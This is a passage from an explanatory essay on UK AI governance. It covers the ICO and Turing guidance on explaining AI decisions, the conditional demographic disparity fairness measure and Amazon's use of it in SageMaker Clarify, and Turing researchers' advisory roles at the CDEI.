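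The fourth task, which the guidance handles best, is to turn the statistics into reasons that make sense for this person. The ICO and the Turing discuss a candidate much like her, whom a model rejected because long periods of unemployment correlate with poor performance. The correlation does not show that gaps in employment cause poor work, and it may not apply to somebody who was caring for a relative. A recruiter should therefore consider whether to give it any weight in her case. Without the penalty, she would score 24 and easily get an interview.

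This can happen only if the recruiter is willing to overrule the software, so the fifth task is to train staff not to trust a system too much or dismiss it without considering it. The last task is to present the explanation, ideally as the start of a conversation with a competent person.

### Weller's research on who uses explanations

While the ICO and the Turing were working out what organisations should tell people, Weller and nine other researchers studied how organisations used explanation tools in practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), they interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use the tools. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how they used them. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit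 body that develops good practice, so they probably cared more about explanation than most.

Even so, explanations rarely reached the public. The most common users were the engineers who had built the model and wanted to find its faults. Of the eight examples of explanation tools in use that the researchers list, five gave explanations to engineers and three to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators. None gave them to the borrower or the person whose review a moderator had removed.

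The interviewees gave several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with field experts' judgement, partly because models pick up accidental patterns in data. Some types of explanation took too long to compute while a customer waited. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate, and some explanations could help an outsider reconstruct private data. Many organisations had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation for.

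These results do not fit well with the views at the round tables, where participants generally thought the technical side was manageable. The two groups may have had different tasks in mind. It is easy to give a customer some account of a decision, but much harder to give one that is quick, true to the model and safe to disclose. The guidance was well ahead of practice in describing global explanations as just as important as local ones, since none of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global explanation. But its six types of explanation are a sensible response to the problem that some organisations did not know what their explanations were for.

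The subject overlaps, but there is no sign that the two Turing groups worked on it together. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing published the guidance under their institutional names, and its introduction lists no individual authors. Its reading lists on algorithms and explanation tools include nothing by Weller or Bhatt. They include the paper on counterfactual explanations that Russell co-wrote but, as with Leslie's guide, a citation is not evidence of collaboration. The interview study was not purely a Turing product either, since Weller also gave two Cambridge affiliations and his co-authors came from several universities and companies.

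The link to Leslie is much stronger. The guidance recommends his 2019 guide for further reading and uses his four-part divisions of both fairness and safety. He very probably wrote or closely shaped these passages, although no credit confirms it.

### Legal force and practical burden

Like Leslie's guide, the guidance has no statutory force but overlaps in places with legal duties, in this case those under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law of which Britain kept its own version after leaving. The ICO is a regulator that can issue fines, which makes its advice easy to mistake for law. Several people who responded to the draft made this mistake, so the ICO changed the wording to make the guidance's status clearer.

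Under the law in 2020, the rejected applicant's rights depended on whether software alone had made the decision. If it had, and the effect was significant, the company owed her meaningful information about the logic involved and a chance to contest the result before a human. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, but the ICO considered the right to one implicit in the binding articles. If a recruiter had made a genuine decision with the software's help, these rights did not apply, but the ICO still expected an explanation under the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability.

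A year after publication the ICO asked 56 organisations what they thought of the guidance. Hackston (2021), who worked at the ICO, described the feedback as positive in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, but participants again said that the guidance was too long and that parts of it were of little use to small firms. The ICO published a separate summary and promised case studies. Hackston wrote that the guidance was having a "material impact" on participants, but gave no example of a company that had changed its system or a person who had received a better explanation.

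The explanations are not always reliable, which makes the burden harder to justify. The ICO and the Turing warn that tools for explaining black-box models approximate them imperfectly and can mislead. They also describe the "Rashomon effect", in which several models fit the same data equally well but rely on different features. The company might tell our applicant that it rejected her because of her career gap, when an equally accurate model would have rejected her for another reason or not at all. The reading list includes a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. The guidance comes close to this position for recruitment but leaves the choice to the company.

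### The law changes

The guidance remained in official use for years, and the government added it to its own website in January 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. The ICO then put a notice on the guidance saying it was under review because of the Act and might change.

The Act changed the rules behind much of the legal section. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that it replaced the GDPR's general ban on significant, wholly automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Companies now have more freedom to let software reject applicants without human involvement, which makes it more important that applicants can understand and challenge the result.

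The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The draft updates the ICO's older guidance on automated decision-making and profiling, not the document it wrote with the Turing. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes a report on automated decisions in recruitment that the ICO also published on 31 March. The ICO had originally planned to finish the guidance in spring 2026, which left almost no time after the consultation.

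The regulator has also decided that voluntary advice is not enough. In June 2026 it told ministers that it would write a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* reports that the code will be statutory and will also cover automated decisions. That would give it a legal standing that the 2020 guidance never had.

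## A fairness test used by Amazon and a seat on a government board

The explainability guidance reached companies through a regulator, whereas Chris Russell's work on fairness did so through Amazon, which sells computing services and AI tools to other organisations. In 2020, while Russell was a group leader in Safe and Ethical AI, he and two colleagues at Oxford recommended a way of measuring discrimination in automated decisions. His co-authors were Sandra Wachter, a specialist in law and ethics, and Brent Mittelstadt, a specialist in data ethics. Amazon released software containing the measure that December.

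### How the measure works

Conditional demographic disparity starts by comparing a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. If women make up more of the rejected applicants than of the accepted ones, the difference is positive and women are at a disadvantage. The "conditional" part means making this comparison separately within subgroups, such as the departments of a university, and then averaging the results so that larger subgroups count for more:

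Subgroup disparity = women's share of rejections − women's share of acceptances

Conditional disparity = sum of (subgroup size × subgroup disparity) ÷ total number of applicants

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of acceptances | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 40 (0.20) | 12 of 60 (0.20) | 0 |
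| Department B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 (0.80) | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 0 |
| Whole university | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 72 of 120 (0.60) | 28 of 80 (0.35) | 0.25 |

The overall disparity for women is 0.25, but the conditional disparity is 0. Department A accepts 60% of both men and women, and department B accepts 20% of both. Women do worse overall because most of them applied to department B.

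This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) demonstrates the measure on the best-known real case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Berkeley accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. In the six departments whose figures are public, women received 46% of the rejections and 32% of the acceptances, a disparity of 0.14. After conditioning on department, women's shares were 40% of the rejections and 42% of the acceptances, very slightly in their favour.

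An average can also hide biases that cancel out. If one department favoured men and another of the same size favoured women to the same degree, the conditional disparity would again be 0. Wachter and colleagues therefore advise testing a group separately when there is already good reason to suspect bias against it.

The measure refines demographic parity, the first of the six definitions in Leslie's guide. Its main practical advantage over comparing error rates is that it needs no record of the true outcome, which the council with the referral model did not have.

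Wachter and colleagues credit the original test to a 2013 paper by Faisal Kamiran and two co-authors, and they took the weighted average from a statistics textbook. Their own contribution was to argue that the measure suited European law, and that courts should use it to see how large a disparity was instead of as a pass-or-fail test. The Oxford Internet Institute overstated the measure's novelty when it announced Amazon's use of it in a press release in April 2021 and called it a "new method".

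### The legal argument

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but only has to do so once the claimant has produced initial evidence of the disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues want the measure to supply that initial evidence.

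They argue that people can often sense when another person is discriminating against them, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software filtered out her CV. Judges, too, have relied heavily on common sense. They could see that a rule against part-time workers would mostly affect women, but they have no such intuition about clicks or browsing habits, so statistics may be the only way to notice discrimination based on them.

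The measure's legal basis is a British case, *Seymour-Smith*, about a rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. The European Court of Justice said the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the court's "gold standard".

The court has often ignored its own standard. In a case about part-time civil servants in Bavaria, it looked only at the people at a disadvantage, 87% of whom were women. Wachter and colleagues show why this approach can fail minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and a rule harms all 10 black employees. If a court asks only whether most of the people harmed are black, the company can pass the test by also harming 10 white employees. Comparing both groups would still reveal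 a disparity, because the rule harms every black employee but only a tenth of the white ones.

This is a good argument against looking at one group alone, but a weaker one for making any single statistic the standard. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes the court's use of statistics as inconsistent and its thresholds as mostly unstated. In a dispute over cuts to large pensions, the court's adviser reasoned that any greater effect on men probably reflected their higher earnings, so the cuts did not worsen an existing inequality. A judge who reasons this way will want to know the cause of a disparity as well as its size.

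Wachter and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that only courts can decide which factors to condition on and how much disparity is too much, so they say fairness cannot be automated. They describe the measure as part of an "early warning system". Like the group comparisons in Leslie's guide, it requires data on protected characteristics.

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues later tested the measure in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023). They trained models on three public datasets and applied a technique for reducing bias. The technique worked differently in each case, and they concluded that whether a system is lawful depends on the facts and the justification offered.

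### What conditioning can hide

The figures from the invented university could also describe an injustice. Suppose department A is instead workers with a high school diploma and department B is workers without one, the men are white workers and the women are black workers, and the decision is about promotion. The company promotes 60% of workers with diplomas and 20% of those without, whatever their race. The conditional disparity is still 0. But if a diploma has nothing to do with the job, the company has no good reason to favour those who have one, and the overall figure of 0.25 is a better guide to the harm.

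*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses a real case of this kind. In 1955 the Duke Power Company in the United States began to require a diploma for promotion, which ruled out many black employees. The Supreme Court found in 1971 that the requirement had little relation to performance and was therefore unlawful. Controlling for diplomas would have removed much of the measured disparity. Controlling for neighbourhood would have the same effect if lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

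Conditioning on department treats any disparity explained by applicants' choice of department as acceptable, but that disparity may still be unfair. For example, a university might fund fewer places in the subjects that women prefer, or its staff might discourage women from applying to department A.

Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for each person's estimated risk or qualification. They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and the gap was much larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for every available variable. But this method needs a clear outcome to predict, such as whether a search finds a weapon. In hiring or child welfare, the recorded outcome may reflect past bias, as Leslie warned.

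In court, leaving the choice of factors to a judge is a reasonable answer to the objection. It does not help much when a company tests its own system, because the company chooses the factor and could try several, then report the one that makes the disparity look smallest.

### Amazon's adoption

Sanjiv Das, a finance professor at Santa Clara University who also worked with Amazon, found the paper and its measure during a literature review for the team building SageMaker Clarify. The tool checks AI models for bias and helps to explain their results. In Amazon Science's article *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*, he said that "the writing just sucked me in" and that the measure was his favourite in the product. Nothing in his account suggests that the Turing arranged for Amazon to adopt it.

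Russell later joined Amazon as a senior applied scientist. An Oxford press release still listed him at the Turing in April 2021, four months after Clarify's launch, so he probably moved after Amazon had chosen the measure. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Amazon's own account of the tool, does not list him as an author.

In Clarify, the customer supplies the attribute to condition on. The software can calculate the disparity in the data used to train a model and in the model's predictions. These were two of 19 bias metrics in Hardt and colleagues' example. In the first few months, 36% of customers' jobs calculated bias metrics, and the rest calculated how much each input had contributed to a result. Hardt and colleagues do not say how often customers used the disparity measure. The two customers they describe in detail, the lender Zopa and the German football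 league, both used Clarify for explanations.

Some customers were in government and some were in Britain, but Hardt and colleagues name no British public body. Their account is good evidence that Amazon made the measure easy to use, but not that anyone changed a system because of it.

Amazon also simplified the proposal in a way that can hide harm to small groups. Wachter and colleagues report each group's shares of acceptances and rejections, whereas Clarify gives a single score. Suppose an employer accepts 490 of 980 majority applicants and 5 of 20 minority applicants. The minority's acceptance rate is half the majority's, but the minority receives only 3% of the rejections and 1% of the acceptances, a disparity of 0.02. In the university example, women's overall acceptance rate was also about half of men's, but the disparity was 0.25. A customer who compared the two scores could badly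 underestimate the harm to the minority. Clarify's other metrics include the ratio of acceptance rates, which would reveal that harm.

Amazon Web Services' documentation for the measure, *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, still cites the 2020 paper and recommends the measure for exploring discrimination under EU and British law. But Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it. In *Clarify availability change*, the company tells users that they can calculate the bias metrics themselves with ordinary data analysis software. The measure requires only counts and a weighted average, so people can easily keep using it without Clarify.

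### Weller and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Weller had a more direct connection to government through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Ministers announced the CDEI in the autumn 2017 Budget to encourage ethical innovation in AI and the use of data, and appointed Weller to its board in 2018. According to its *Two year review* (2021), the CDEI grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, with a budget of £4.5m for 2021–22.

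The board oversaw the CDEI, an advisory body that could investigate a subject, publish its findings and recommend changes, but could not make rules or compel a department to act. Ministers and regulators decided what to do with its advice. A board member could influence what the CDEI told government, but had no direct power over policy.

In November 2020 the CDEI published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions, covering policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. The CDEI concluded that organisations remain accountable for their decisions whether software or people make them. It also called for more transparency about algorithms in the public sector, and for industry standards and professional services to help organisations use algorithms fairly. The CDEI then worked with the Central Digital and Data Office, part of the Cabinet Office, which was developing a standard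 for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms. The two bodies asked members of the public what information they would find meaningful.

These subjects were close to Weller's research, and that month he wrote a comment piece for the Daily Telegraph arguing that humans cannot escape accountability for decisions made by AI. The timing and theme suggest that he supported the review's main conclusion, but they do not show that he wrote any of the review or persuaded the rest of the board. No known source credits him with a particular finding.

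The CDEI published its other major review, on online targeting, in February 2020. The review recommended regulating the systems that social media platforms use to select content and advertisements. The CDEI later said that the draft Online Safety Bill had adopted the spirit of its recommendations. Vidgen, from Margetts's programme, advised the parliamentary committee that examined the bill, so people from both Turing groups were connected to it through separate bodies.

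The first board's term ended in 2021. The government disbanded the CDEI's advisory board in 2023 and renamed the organisation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. By then it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CFI, a Cambridge research centre where Weller also works, still listed the CDEI among his boards in a profile from about early 2024, so the profile does not reliably show how long he served.

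### Margetts's seats and the record of joint work

Margetts held several seats of her own, so Weller's does not set him apart from her. Her profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists the Home Office Scientific Advisory Council and the UK Smart Data Council. An older statement in the same profile adds the Digital Economy Council, which the culture secretary chaired, and the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute. On paper, the Digital Economy Council brought her closer to a minister than the CDEI brought Weller. But her positions were also advisory, and a list of seats does not show whose advice ministers followed.

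Both leaders also worked with international bodies. Margetts joined a United Nations committee on public administration in 2025, and Weller was a member of a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics. Weller also co-wrote a 2024 paper on a policy subject, the use of computing power to govern AI.

The research also mixed technical and social questions. Wachter and colleagues devoted much of their fairness paper to European case law and only a few pages to mathematics. The Public Policy Programme's ethics team produced its own workbook on fairness (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The team thanked Margetts and Dorobantu for their support and the ICO for helping to test the activities.

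There is much less evidence that the two groups worked together. They have no known joint project, paper, event or policy submission on fairness, and no known work of these kinds on any subject names both Weller and Margetts. The groups may have exchanged ideas informally, or contributed to documents that the Turing published without individual credits.

The closest link between Margetts's programme and the fairness paper is the Oxford Internet Institute, where Wachter and Mittelstadt worked. Margetts had directed the institute until April 2018 and was still a professor there. The paper also lists the Turing as an affiliation for all three authors, and some of their funding came from EPSRC through the Turing. Margetts very likely knew Wachter and Mittelstadt, but there is no evidence that she or her programme had any part in the paper.
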